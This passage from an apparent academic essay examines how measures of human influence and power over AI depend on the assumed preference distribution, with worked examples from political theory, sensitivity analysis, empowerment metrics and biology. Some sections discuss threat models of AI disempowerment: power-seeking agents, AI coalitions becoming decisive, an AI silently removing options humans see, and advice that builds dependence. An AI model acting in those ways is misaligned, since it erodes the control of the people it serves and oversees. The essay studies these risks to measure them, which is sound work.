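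Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, also considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might wish. He dismisses the idea, partly because he thinks no robot could update the law as people's sense of their own interests changed. This prediction about technology may not hold for long. But his objection implies that a system could serve people's present wishes perfectly and still be unacceptable if it couldn't follow their later ones.

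Pettit worries even more about changes in the ruler's will than in what people want. Under a benevolent despot, people may get whatever they ask for, but only while he remains benevolent. Pettit compares these people to slaves with a kind master. A virtuous ruler would be more reliable, but people would still depend on him not becoming corrupt or weak-willed.

A search over preferences alone can't detect this dependence. Let Z be 1 while the ruler is benevolent and 0 if he stops, so that Y = X × Z. While Z is 1, every response ratio is 1. The analyst has to search over Z as well, which lowers the minimum ratio to 0. She should do the same when the public gets its way only because an AI company chooses to follow its requests.

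### Refusals that a good constitution makes

Suppose a constitution forbids the state from rejecting benefit claims because of the claimant's religion, and the government fully grants every other demand the public might make about AI. If the analyst adds a demand for religious discrimination to S, the lowest response ratio is 0, the same score that a government that ignored the public completely would get.

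Another of Pettit's examples suggests why some refusals can leave you in control. You sometimes travel abroad on impulse and regret the cost, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over for this weekend, he isn't dominating you, because he is following your instructions. The response ratio is 0 for travelling this weekend but 1 for travelling in two weeks.

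The analyst can therefore remove some false alarms by measuring influence over a longer period. If people could amend the constitution within ten years, the ratio over ten years may be 1 even if the ratio over one year is 0. A constitution that rightly makes some protections permanent would still cause a false alarm.

A defender of the worst-case test can reply that the analyst should test only permissible preferences. Pettit's work offers one way to identify them. He describes a committee whose members may argue for a proposal only with considerations they present as relevant from everyone's point of view, so they can't defend a policy just by saying that it would benefit their own constituents. An analyst could exclude any demand that nobody could defend in such a committee, which would probably rule out demands for religious discrimination.

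This reply has a drawback, because the list of permissible preferences can determine the result. Suppose a government fully grants demands for more AI, grants half of any modest cut and refuses a complete ban. The lowest ratio is 0. If officials persuade the analyst that preferring a ban is impermissible, the lowest ratio rises to 0.5. If they also persuade her that preferring cuts is impermissible, it rises to 1. The government would still respond to each demand in the same way, and the preferences she excluded are the ones a reader worried about AI would most want her to test.

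Pettit emphasises that citizens disagree about which laws are fair, and he looks for constraints on the state that everyone is ready to accept. An analyst could use surveys to find out which constraints people accept. This would take the decision away from officials, but it would also tie the list of constraints to present opinion, which counterfactual preferences are meant to go beyond. It seems better to keep contested demands in the test, publish the lowest ratio with and without them, and name each demand the government refuses so that readers can judge the refusals.

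### Smoothed analysis

A single odd refusal can determine the worst case even if almost nobody would ever run into it. Computer scientists had a similar problem with algorithms, whose longest running time may come from an input that hardly ever occurs. An average over inputs avoids this, but depends on a distribution that may be unrealistic. Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis combines the two approaches. An imaginary adversary picks the worst starting input, nature adds a little random noise, and the analyst averages over the noise. For a running time T,

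Worst case: maximum over x of T(x)

Average case: E[T(X)], with X from a stated distribution

Smoothed case: maximum over x of E[T(x + noise)]

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia 2020) applies this idea to voting. The adversary assigns each voter a distribution over rankings from a stated set, and the analyst averages over the votes these distributions produce. Xia proposes this because the two usual ways of avoiding worst-case results have drawn heavy criticism. One assumes that voters hold only certain patterns of preference, which resembles a list of permissible demands. The other assumes a single distribution, such as the impartial culture.

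Xia proves that, as the number of voters grows and the number of candidates stays fixed, the smoothed probability of a majority cycle either vanishes exponentially fast or doesn't vanish. Which outcome occurs depends on the set of distributions available to the adversary.

Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, explain when noise removes a voting rule's failures. They start from a fixed set of votes, perturb each vote independently, and ask whether the rule still fails to have some desirable property. If the failures lie on or near thin boundaries between regions, such as exact ties, almost any noise will move the votes away from them. If the failures fill a large region, an adversary can choose starting votes deep inside it, and a little noise won't move them out.

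The same distinction separates an isolated refusal from a systematic one. Suppose a drafting error makes a department refuse any change between 0.499 and 0.501 but grant every other change in full. Its lowest response ratio is 0. If uniform noise then shifts the public's preference by up to 0.05 in either direction, the department refuses at most 2% of the resulting preferences, so the lowest average ratio is 0.98. Under Rule B, the lowest average ratio is still 0, because a preference near zero stays within the range that the department ignores even after the noise is added.

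More noise moves the test towards an ordinary average. With shifts of up to 0.5, Rule B's lowest average ratio is 0.6. With shifts of up to 1, it is 0.8, which is the average over the full range. The analyst therefore has to justify the amount of noise much as she would have to justify a distribution.

The analyst also can't copy the noise from these voting models. Both models add noise independently for each voter, so it largely cancels out in a big population, as coin-flip votes do. To test influence over a whole public, she needs a shock that moves many people together.

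Flanigan and colleagues also raise a problem with extreme changes of opinion. Earlier guarantees assumed that noise could turn any ranking into any other with probability at least q, and their bounds contained a factor of 1/q^(3/2). But a small shock is unlikely to reverse someone's whole ranking, so q can be very small. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of candidates it orders differently from the original. With five candidates, a complete reversal changes ten pairs. If φ is 0.1, q is about 7 in 100 billion, and the factor exceeds a thousand trillion.

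Under this more realistic noise, the voting rules that benefited least were those whose results can stay the same through many small changes in voters' rankings. Rule B is insensitive in this way. Small shocks also rarely produce extreme demands, so an analyst who wants to test a demand for a ban must let the adversary start near that demand.

Xia thinks worst-case analysis may be desirable for rare, high-stakes decisions such as political elections, while smoothed analysis suits frequent, low-stakes ones. By that standard, an analyst could use the smoothed test for an agency's routine software adjustments. The worst-case test is better suited to the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, since people might have only one chance to refuse it.

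### Limits on the worst distribution

A search for the worst distribution needs limits even if every demand is permissible. If a distribution puts all its probability on one preference, E[Y|X] takes only one value and has no variance. The variance share is then

0 / Var(Z) = 0

This holds for every function f, as long as Z varies. An analyst who allowed every distribution would therefore give every institution a score of zero. Using the slope doesn't solve the problem, because the slope is undefined when preferences don't vary.

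She could require a minimum spread or allow only distributions of a certain shape. The table gives the lowest variance share for Rules A and B and for the department that always follows the public, with Var(Z) again 0.01.

| Permitted distributions | Follows the public | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any within ±1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any within ±1 with a standard deviation of at least 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
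| Flat over ±a, with a between 0.2 and 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Flat over ±a, with a between 0.5 and 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The minimum spread makes the test informative about the department that follows the public. Rules A and B still score zero, because the analyst can put all the probability where the outcome doesn't change. That range is between 0.3 and 0.9 for Rule A and within ±0.2 for Rule B. The last two rows use similar families of distributions but rank the rules in opposite orders. An analyst who searches for the worst distribution still has to choose which set of distributions to search.

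### Hart and Gremaud's search

Hart and Gremaud have a way to build the set around a distribution that the analyst already uses. They treat the total Sobol index as a function of the inputs' joint probability density, p, and look for the small change in p that alters the index most. For the public's preference, with Z independent of X, the total index is

T(p) = E[(f(X, Z) − f(X′, Z))²] / (2 Var(Y))

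where X′ is a second, independent draw of the preference, with everything else held the same.

The next step is to differentiate T with respect to p. Write F for half the average squared difference and G for Var(Y), so that T = F/G. If DF and DG are the rates at which F and G change when the density changes in some direction, the quotient rule gives

DT = (DF − T × DG) / G

To make the search manageable, Hart and Gremaud divide the range of the inputs into boxes, with an algorithm that makes the boxes smaller where f varies more. They change the density by a constant amount aᵢ within each box i. Let dᵢ be the derivative of the index for an increase in box i, and bᵢ the lowest density in that box. The overall effect is approximately the sum of aᵢdᵢ, and requiring |aᵢ| ≤ bᵢ ensures that no density becomes negative. The largest effect therefore comes from

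aᵢ = bᵢ × sign(dᵢ)

In other words, Hart and Gremaud raise the index by adding as much density as allowed wherever this increases it and removing density everywhere else. They do the reverse to lower it. They multiply the changes by a factor δ between −1 and 1, rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, and recalculate the index by reweighting the existing samples, without evaluating f again. They use the largest δ that keeps the relative sampling error of every index within a set multiple of its original value, 1.5 in their examples.

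One test of Rule A starts with the uniform distribution from −1 to 1, keeps the distribution of Z fixed, and uses three boxes with boundaries at −0.2 and 0.2. The middle box contributes less than its share of the variance, so adding density there lowers the index. With δ = −0.5, the density rises by half in the middle box and falls by half in the other two. After rescaling, the middle box has a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.20. X and Z add together here, so the total index equals the variance share, which falls from 0.78 to 0.74. For Rule B, the same change lowers the index only from 0.97 to 0.96.

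With δ = −1, the outer boxes would be empty, leaving the historical distribution, under which the indices are 0.57 and 0. Only a fifth of the samples would keep any weight, so Hart and Gremaud's limit on sampling error would probably rule out such a large change.

### What the perturbations changed

Hart and Gremaud's simplest test used the function

f = 1.5X₁ + 1.25X₂ + X₃

with each input independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The variances are equal, so the original indices are proportional to the squares of the coefficients: 36/77, 25/77 and 16/77, or about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21.

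The perturbation that changed the three indices most in total lowered all of them but left their relative importance the same. A second search divided each index by the sum of the three and found the perturbation that changed these normalised values most. It lowered the first index and raised the other two. An analyst who looked only at absolute changes would have missed that the comparison between inputs was uncertain.

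All three indices can fall together when a change in the joint density makes the inputs correlated. The total index counts only the variance that remains once the other inputs are known, and less remains when the inputs are correlated. In Hart and Gremaud's example with normal inputs and the same function, the first index falls from 0.47 to 0.16 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Similarly, the total index for public preference could fall because the public and AI developers came to want similar things, even if f stayed the same.

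For measuring influence, it is usually better to keep X independent of Z and change only their separate distributions. Hart and Gremaud developed another version of their method that does this. In a linear example with ten inputs, this version found larger changes than the joint method because it could divide each input's range more finely. The largest changes came from moving probability towards the ends of an input's range. In a nine-input model of a contaminant spreading through a fluid, one perturbation moved the input originally ranked first down to fifth.

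### Preferences the search cannot reach

For measures of influence, the main limitation of reweighting is that it can't add preferences that the original distribution excluded. Hart and Gremaud acknowledge that their perturbations can't change the distribution's support, because the analyst has no samples from outside it.

Under the historical distribution, every preference lies within ±0.2, and under Rule B the department ignores them all. The variance share stays at 0 no matter how the analyst reweights the samples, so she might conclude that this result is perfectly robust.

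Now suppose she moves a small part of the probability, ε, from the historical distribution to the uniform distribution over ±1. The variance of Rule B's response under the uniform distribution is 0.331, so under the mixture it is 0.331ε, and

Variance share = 0.331ε / (0.331ε + 0.01)

| Probability moved | Rule A, variance share | Rule A, slope | Rule B, variance share | Rule B, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
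| 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Moving 1% of the probability to the uniform distribution raises Rule B's variance share from 0 to 0.25, and moving 5% raises it to 0.62, above Rule A's. A fifth of the uniform distribution lies within the historical range of ±0.2, so these changes put only 0.8% and 4% of the probability outside that range. These small changes have a large effect because the department grants preferences outside the range in full, and variance depends on the square of the response.

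Hart and Gremaud suggest a partial remedy for cases where the support is uncertain: starting from a mixture of distributions with different ranges. An analyst could begin with the 5% mixture and then perturb it, but she would need to know f for the added preferences. This would require more runs if f is a computer model, or knowing how officials would respond to demands that people may never have made if f is a government.

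### Stating several distributions

In a framework by Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2018), which Hart and Gremaud describe, the analyst names the alternative distributions herself and assigns a prior probability to each. She can draw samples from a mixture of these distributions and reweight them to calculate the index under each one, without further evaluations of f. The mixture covers the range of every distribution she names, so it can include preferences that the historical distribution leaves out.

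For example, an analyst can draw samples from an equal mixture of the historical, cross-national and uniform distributions. The analyst can then recover the uniform distribution by multiplying the weights of samples within ±0.2 by 0.375, leaving those between 0.2 and 0.5 from zero unchanged, and multiplying the rest by 3. Multiplying the weights of samples within ±0.2 by 1.875 and dropping the others recovers the historical distribution.

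Hart and Gremaud object that the possible distributions are hard to specify, and that a short list chosen by hand will probably reveal smaller changes than their automated search. That is plausible when everyone agrees on the support. When the dispute is about which preferences to include, a short list can reveal much larger changes. For Rule B, a search starting from the historical distribution would never find the variance share of 0.97 that the uniform distribution gives. An analyst can combine the methods by listing the distributions that people defend and running the automated search around each.

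She should be careful about averaging the results, because the ranking can depend on how she weights the three distributions. With equal weights, the average variance share is 0.70 for Rule A and 0.62 for Rule B. If the historical distribution's weight fell below about 23%, with the rest split equally between the other two, Rule B would have the higher average. If she publishes the three results separately, she doesn't have to choose weights, and readers can see that Rule B's variance share is zero under one of the distributions.

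## The distributions implied by current measures of human power over AI

Most proposed measures of human power over AI do not explicitly specify a preference distribution, but their formulas still determine which preferences count and how heavily.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham's metric, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, gives equal weight to every goal on a list. A goal is a set of states of the world, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. The calculation starts with her capability to attain each goal, C. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal, and otherwise

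C now = γ × E[C at the next step]

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. C is therefore the probability that she will attain the goal, discounted for delay. It depends on what the AI does and on a model of how she would act if she had that goal, so nobody needs to know which goal she really has. Her individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum covers every goal on the list, and ζ is greater than 1.

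Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Their neutrality axiom requires power to depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. Together with three other axioms, it implies that power is an increasing function of a sum over goals, with every goal's C transformed in the same way. A preference for reliability makes that transformation curve upwards, so that one goal certain to be achieved counts for more than two goals with a 50% chance each. The transformation is narrowed to C^ζ by requiring that delaying every goal equally never changes a comparison of power. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated choices. Someone who can choose among 4 options in one matter and 8 in another has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 8.

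Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If each outcome instead has probability 1/k whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ)log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because they think these two values should be equally far from zero. With four outcomes, the values are then 2 and −2.

Suppose a benefit claimant can attain four goals for certain. Ignoring delay, her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Now add twelve goals that she can't attain. Each adds nothing to the sum, so she still has 2 bits, although the average of C over the list falls from 1 to 0.25. Heitzig and Potham have a separate axiom that adding an unreachable goal must leave power unchanged.

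That axiom removes half of the problem with splitting items on an equally weighted list. Dividing a refused demand into several no longer lowers the score, but dividing an attainable goal still raises it. Neutrality also prevents an analyst from giving important goals more weight. If an AI system took away the claimant's right to have a person decide her claim, but let her choose among four typefaces for the decision letter, her attainable goals would increase from four to seven and her power from 2 bits to 2.8.

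Overlapping goals can give a person measured power over something that nobody affects. Suppose software handles half of all claims regardless of what anyone wants. If the list of goals divides the possible percentages into separate bands, only the band that contains 50% has a C of 1, and the claimant has 0 bits. If the list is "below 10%", "at least 10%", "at least 20%", "at least 30%" and "at least 40%", the last four all have a C of 1, and she has 2 bits. The axioms permit both lists, since they require only that every state belong to at least one goal.

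Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the result, by accident or through manipulation. They suggest making each state in the AI's world model a goal, so that the analyst would no longer choose the list. The number of goals would then depend on how finely the model divides the world, and they want independent researchers to test that choice too.

They also suggest replacing the plain sum with an expected value under a prior over goals, which the AI would update as it learned what people want. Because the probabilities in a prior add up to 1, unreachable goals would again affect the result. With equal probabilities on the four attainable goals and the twelve unreachable ones, the expected value of C² is 0.25, which gives −2 bits instead of 2. As the AI became more certain of what the claimant wants now, it would give less weight to her other possible goals. In the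 limit, the metric would measure only how reliably she gets what she wants now.

### What other people might want

C also depends on how other people behave, which Heitzig and Potham average over all the goals those people might have. If every combination of goals gets equal weight, this is the same assumption as in the coin-flip model of voting.

Suppose a million citizens vote on whether to use AI in benefit decisions, and each has one of two goals, yes or no. A citizen's chance of deciding the result is again about 0.0008, so she gets what she wants with a probability of about 0.5004. Her power is log₂(2 × 0.5004²), almost exactly the −1 bit she would have if a coin toss decided. If an AI system always chose yes, C would be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and her power would be 0 bits, so replacing the referendum with that system would increase every citizen's measured power.

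Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that avoids this, which is to measure a group's collective power over goals its members share. Together the citizens can bring about either result, so the referendum gives them 1 bit and the AI system's fixed choice gives them 0. Measuring the influence of a whole public requires this collective version.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed an older metric, called "empowerment", in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions, A, and the states that result, S:

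Empowerment = maximum over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S|A)]

H(S) is the entropy of the resulting state, which measures its uncertainty in bits, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the information that actions carry about outcomes. The distribution p(A) is over actions, but it amounts to a preference distribution if each action requests a particular outcome.

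Empowerment is a maximum over distributions, so it is an upper limit on the information that people's actual choices carry about outcomes. Suppose a department grants whichever of four requests people make. If each is equally likely, requests carry 2 bits of information about outcomes. If people make one request 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, requests carry only 0.24 bits. Empowerment is 2 bits in both cases, because it is calculated from the most informative distribution of requests instead of people's real habits.

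Choosing the distribution that maximizes the information shows how much control is possible, but it can hide the fact that a request is being ignored. Suppose claimants can ask for a human reviewer, an AI reviewer, or whichever is faster. The department grants the first two requests but tosses a coin when anyone asks for the faster reviewer. If the three requests are equally likely, they carry 0.67 bits of information about which reviewer is assigned. The maximum is 1 bit, which is reached only when the ignored request has a probability of zero. A worst-case search would instead put all the probability on that request.

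Empowerment also takes no account of human error. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks the action that leads to her goal with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where k is the number of options and β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 3, her power under their metric is 1.6 bits with 4 options, peaks at about 2.4 bits with 19, and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. Empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, to 6.6 bits at 100. An AI system that maximised it would therefore offer as many options as possible, even if people could no longer find the ones they wanted.

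Heitzig and Potham object to empowerment mainly because it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also says that it is hard to compute. Heitzig and Potham's own metric is still closely related to empowerment, and is always at least as high if each outcome is a goal, ζ is 1, and people never make mistakes.

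### POWER and the distribution of rewards

Alexander Turner and colleagues devised a measure called POWER to study when AI agents would tend to seek power, but it can also describe a person's position. It states its distribution openly. A reward function R assigns a value to each outcome, and the analyst chooses a distribution D over reward functions. Leaving aside a normalisation,

POWER(s) = average over R from D of the best value attainable from state s under R

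The choice of D can greatly change the measured loss of power. Suppose there are sixteen possible outcomes, and an AI system reduces the number that a person can attain from sixteen to four. If D draws each outcome's value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n attainable outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so POWER falls from 0.94 to 0.80, a loss of 15%. If D instead assigns a value of 1 to one outcome, chosen uniformly at random, and 0 to the rest, POWER falls from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 75%. Analysts who expect people to be happy with a second choice will therefore find much less disempowerment than those who expect people to care about only one outcome.

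Both distributions are permutation invariant, meaning that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change any probabilities. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses this property to prove that a randomly generated agent is at least as likely to choose an option that leads to a larger set of prospects as one that leads to a smaller set, provided the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. This is because the best prospect in the smaller set is as likely to be better than the best in the relabelled copy as it is to be worse, and adding prospects to the copy can't make its best prospect worse.

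POWER ranks situations in the same way. Under any permutation-invariant distribution, someone who can attain either of two outcomes has at least as much POWER as someone who can attain only a third. Without that symmetry, the ranking can reverse. If there is a 90% chance that a person values only the third outcome and a 5% chance for each of the others, POWER is 0.1 for someone who can attain either of the first two and 0.9 for someone who can attain only the third. Real preferences about AI are unlikely to be symmetric, since far more people want a correct benefit decision than an incorrect one. An analyst who assumes symmetry deliberately sets aside what she knows about people, as Felsenthal and Machover did behind their veil of ignorance.

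### Loss measured against the initial preference

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls a distribution over rewards "the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems" and tries to do without one. He models an AI that can only give advice. A person follows the advice in a fraction ε of her decisions and does what she would have done anyway in the rest. Her reliance on it changes over time:

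ε next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and no initial reliance, ε reaches 0.54 after ten rounds and eventually settles at 0.67.

Oberman defines the person's power as the value she can guarantee whatever the AI tells her, calculated separately for every utility function she might have. Suppose she faces the same choice each round, with the option she wants worth 1 and the others 0. Even if the AI gives her the worst possible advice, she gets what she wants in the 1 − ε of rounds when she ignores it. After ten rounds, her guarantee has fallen from 1 to 0.46.

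Oberman proves that, as long as the AI can recommend anything a person could do herself, relying on it more never raises her guarantee under any utility function. This result doesn't depend on a preference distribution, so analysts who disagree about the weights will disagree about how much of the guarantee she has lost, but none can conclude that it has grown.

To express the loss as one number, however, Oberman uses only the utility function she started with, u₀:

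Loss = value she could attain alone at the start − expected value as things actually go

Both terms use u₀, so this index puts all the weight on one preference. He justifies this by saying that the person has only one utility function. He leaves changes in what she wants out of his model and plans to study them later.

The index uses a person's original wishes as a fixed reference point, so an AI can't reduce the measured loss by manipulating her into wanting whatever it delivers. But the reference point also stays fixed when she changes her mind for good reasons. If she came to want something else and the AI kept delivering what she first wanted, the measured loss would be zero.

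The index can also be zero while she becomes dependent on the AI. If the AI in the example always recommends what she wants, she gets it every round and the loss is 0, even though her guarantee is 0.46. Oberman accounts for this by splitting the index into three parts: the harm from steering the world away from its original state, plus the fall in her guarantee, minus a credit for a benevolent AI. Here the harm from steering is 0, and the credit of 0.54 cancels the fall in her guarantee. Anyone who uses the index should publish the parts as well as the total, because the credit disappears if the AI stops giving good advice.

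### Decisive coalitions

The measures so far mostly describe one person. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model groups of humans and AIs. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many humans and AIs those contain.

Social choice theorists usually call a coalition decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else prefers. If Moon and Boudreaux follow this convention, a coalition that would prevail against only 99.9% of non-members' possible preferences isn't decisive. The test needs no probabilities because it covers every combination of preferences. If a coalition only had to prevail usually, the analyst would need a distribution to define "usually".

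In a committee of three humans and two AIs that decides by simple majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. One consists only of humans, six have two humans and one AI, and three have one human and two AIs. Every minimal coalition includes a human, so the AIs can't decide anything alone. If an AI replaces one of the humans, the three AIs become decisive by themselves, and the average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

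These counts show who could prevail but not how often it would matter. Suppose the two AIs in the original committee are copies of one model and always vote together. They then settle every question on which the three humans disagree. That is 75% of questions if the humans vote like independent coin flips, 50% if each possible number of yes votes among the humans is equally likely, and close to zero if the humans nearly always agree. The coalitions are the same in all three cases, so an analyst who wants to know how often the AIs determine the result still needs a preference distribution.

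Like other indicators of how much AI does, the counts don't distinguish an AI that pursues its own aims from one that votes exactly as a citizen instructs it.

Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Even one trivial exception would keep a group out of this state. For example, a committee wouldn't have reached it if AIs controlled every decision except the color of the letterhead, which humans chose. The end state is therefore a poor warning sign, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend monitoring the composition of coalitions over time.

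RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) describes a subtler way for humans to lose power, in which AI never votes but selects the options humans see. A committee of humans may be decisive over every pair of options it receives and still be unable to choose one that an AI removed. To detect this, an analyst has to include the removed options in her list of choices. Omitting them has the same effect as leaving a preference out of a distribution's support.

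Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations. Like a historical distribution, the override rate weights preferences by how often people actually hold them. If an agency's staff override 1% of recommendations, they may agree with the other 99%, or they may lack the time or authority to object. Testing the system with recommendations that staff are known to oppose would help distinguish these explanations.

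### When the weights reverse the ranking

Suppose a claimant can choose whether the department's staff decide her claim, software decides it and staff check the result, or software decides it alone. She wants staff to decide. The department is considering two reforms. Under one, staff decide every claim, whatever claimants ask for. Under the other, claimants can choose only between software with a staff check and software alone.

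| Measure | Present system | Staff decide every claim | Choice of two software options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER, if she values one option and each is equally likely | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Oberman's loss, from her initial preference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By Heitzig and Potham's metric, the reform that has staff decide every claim removes all of her power, and the choice of software options leaves her with most of it. By Oberman's index, the reform removes none of her power, and the choice of software options removes all of it.

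Only the difference in weights affects how the formulas rank the reforms here. Each option is either certain or impossible under each reform, so ζ has no effect, and the logarithm doesn't change the order. If her wanting staff to decide has weight w and preferences for the software options split the rest, the weighted share of preferences she could satisfy is w when staff decide every claim and 1 − w when she can choose only between the software options. The ranking reverses at w = 1/2. Equal weighting sets w to 1/3 and Oberman's index sets it to 1, so they rank the reforms in opposite orders.

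Oberman also identifies when such reversals are impossible. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if she can bring about every future in the first that she could bring about in the second. The best value she can attain is then at least as high under every utility function. Any measure that never falls when someone gains options preserves this order, whatever its weights. Heitzig and Potham's metric can violate it, because extra options lower the score when people make mistakes.

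Both reforms only remove options from the present system, so an analyst can conclude, before choosing any weights, that neither increases the claimant's power. She can't rank the reforms against each other without weights, because each allows something the other forbids. Many real AI systems will likewise remove some options people had and add new ones, so whether a measure shows a gain or a loss will depend on how heavily it weighs the lost options.

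## Does influence mean what people exercise or what they could exercise?

A claimant who wants staff to decide her claim wouldn't use a right to choose software. Removing that right reduces her influence only if influence includes what she could achieve with preferences she doesn't have. A historical distribution of preferences suits an analyst measuring the influence people exercise, but measuring the influence they could exercise requires a wider distribution. Philosophers of biology have had much the same dispute about genes and have quantified it.

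### Actual and possible variation in biology

A dimmer gives finer control over a light than an on-off switch does. Philosophers call this fineness of control causal specificity. Some use it to explain why biologists describe DNA as carrying information, although many other causes are involved in making a protein. Changes to a gene's DNA can alter any of the amino acids that make up the protein, whereas changes to the enzyme that copies the gene affect only whether the cell makes the protein and how quickly.

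Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a quantity. If C is the cause and E the effect,

Specificity = H(E) − H(E|do(C))

Here H is entropy in bits, and do(C) means that an experimenter sets the cause instead of observing it. The result is the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause. Empowerment is the highest value of this mutual information under any distribution over a person's actions, with those actions as the cause.

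Suppose each state of the cause always produces its own distinct effect. Then H(E|do(C)) is zero, and

Specificity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of state i. A dimmer with eight settings scores 3 bits if all eight are equally likely and 0 if it always stays at one. Griffiths and colleagues therefore hold that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause.

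Three philosophers have suggested different sets of states for the distribution to cover. Kenneth Waters emphasises causes that actually vary in the population under study. James Woodward's definition covers the possible states of the cause, whether or not they occur. Marcel Weber counts only the possible states that are biologically relevant.

### The Dscam gene

The choice matters a lot for Dscam, a fruit-fly gene. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the DNA into RNA, cuts out some sections and splices the rest together. A fly's cells can make 38,016 variants from this gene by keeping different sections. Griffiths and colleagues treated the variants as equally likely, so splicing scored log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. They assumed that the neurons in a fly's brain all carry the same Dscam DNA, so DNA scored 0.

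In some other cases, the amounts for splicing and DNA are closer. Humans have two related genes with three splice variants each, which gives 1.6 bits for splicing and 1 bit for DNA. A class of about 100 vertebrate genes with roughly 150 variants each gives 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 bits for DNA.

DNA's score of 0 in the fly means only that the gene doesn't vary among the cells compared. The protein might still change if the gene did. Lewontin had found the same ambiguity in the analysis of variance.

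Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects that the 15.2 bits don't measure actual variation either, because the variants are unlikely to be equally common. He notes that Griffiths and colleagues lacked data on the real frequencies. Neves, Zucker and colleagues (2004), in *Stochastic yet biased expression of multiple Dscam splice variants by individual cells*, found that different cell types favour different variants. If one variant made up half the total and the others shared the rest equally, splicing would score 8.6 bits, or 2.0 bits if that one variant made up 90%.

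The published figure combines variants that cells actually make with weights that nobody observed. An analyst of public opinion could similarly list every position a public has held since 1990 and weight them all equally, even one it held for only a month, but she should not call the result a measure of exercised influence.

### Weber's relevance test

Weber objects that a score based on actual variation depends heavily on which population the analyst picks and how common each state is in it, which makes comparisons between contexts difficult even with better data. In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* (2017), he gives the example of immature red blood cells, which under some conditions make only one protein. Genes do the same job in these cells as in others, but their score on a measure of actual variation would be zero.

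Counting everything that is physically possible creates the opposite problem. Cells translate genes using molecules called tRNAs, which each deliver a particular amino acid. If someone could reassign the tRNAs after every step, she could build any protein from any gene. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so for a protein 333 amino acids long, the tRNAs would score 333 × log₂ 20, or about 1,439 bits, the same as DNA. Such scenarios, which Weber calls "mad", are physically possible but have no bearing on how cells work.

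He proposes to count a possible state only if natural processes could produce it with non-negligible probability and the rest of the organism could still function normally. Two mutations within a few generations pass this test. Weber counts the proteins that differ from the original at two of the 333 links:

(333 × 332 / 2) × 20² = 22,111,200

This gives DNA 24.4 bits, well above the 15.2 for splicing.

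The count is somewhat too high, because a point mutation changes only one letter of DNA and can't turn every amino acid into every other. The gene for such a protein has 999 letters, each of which can change to three others, so two point mutations can produce at most about 4.5 million sequences ((999 × 998 / 2) × 3²). That limits the score to 22.1 bits, which still supports Weber's conclusion.

The weights matter much more than this correction. To get 24.4 bits, Weber also assumes that all the variants are equally likely, although an unmutated gene is far more common than any particular mutant. If a double mutation occurred in one cell in a million, and the other cells kept the original sequence, DNA would score less than 0.0001 bits. This isn't inconsistent, since Weber never claims to measure actual frequencies. But his test only determines which variants have nonzero probability, and the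 analyst still has to choose the weights. In the 2017 paper, Weber sets the weights aside because they are hard to estimate, and counts the states a cause can take.

### Applying the test even-handedly

A relevance test is fair only if the analyst is equally strict about every cause. Griffiths and colleagues insisted on this, and argued that splicing machinery also evolves, so its normal variation is greater than any one population shows. Weber replies that the comparison has to hold the gene fixed while the machinery varies. The machinery finds where to cut by recognising short signals in the RNA. A gene is unlikely to contain a second set of signals that altered machinery could use, so splicing would stop.

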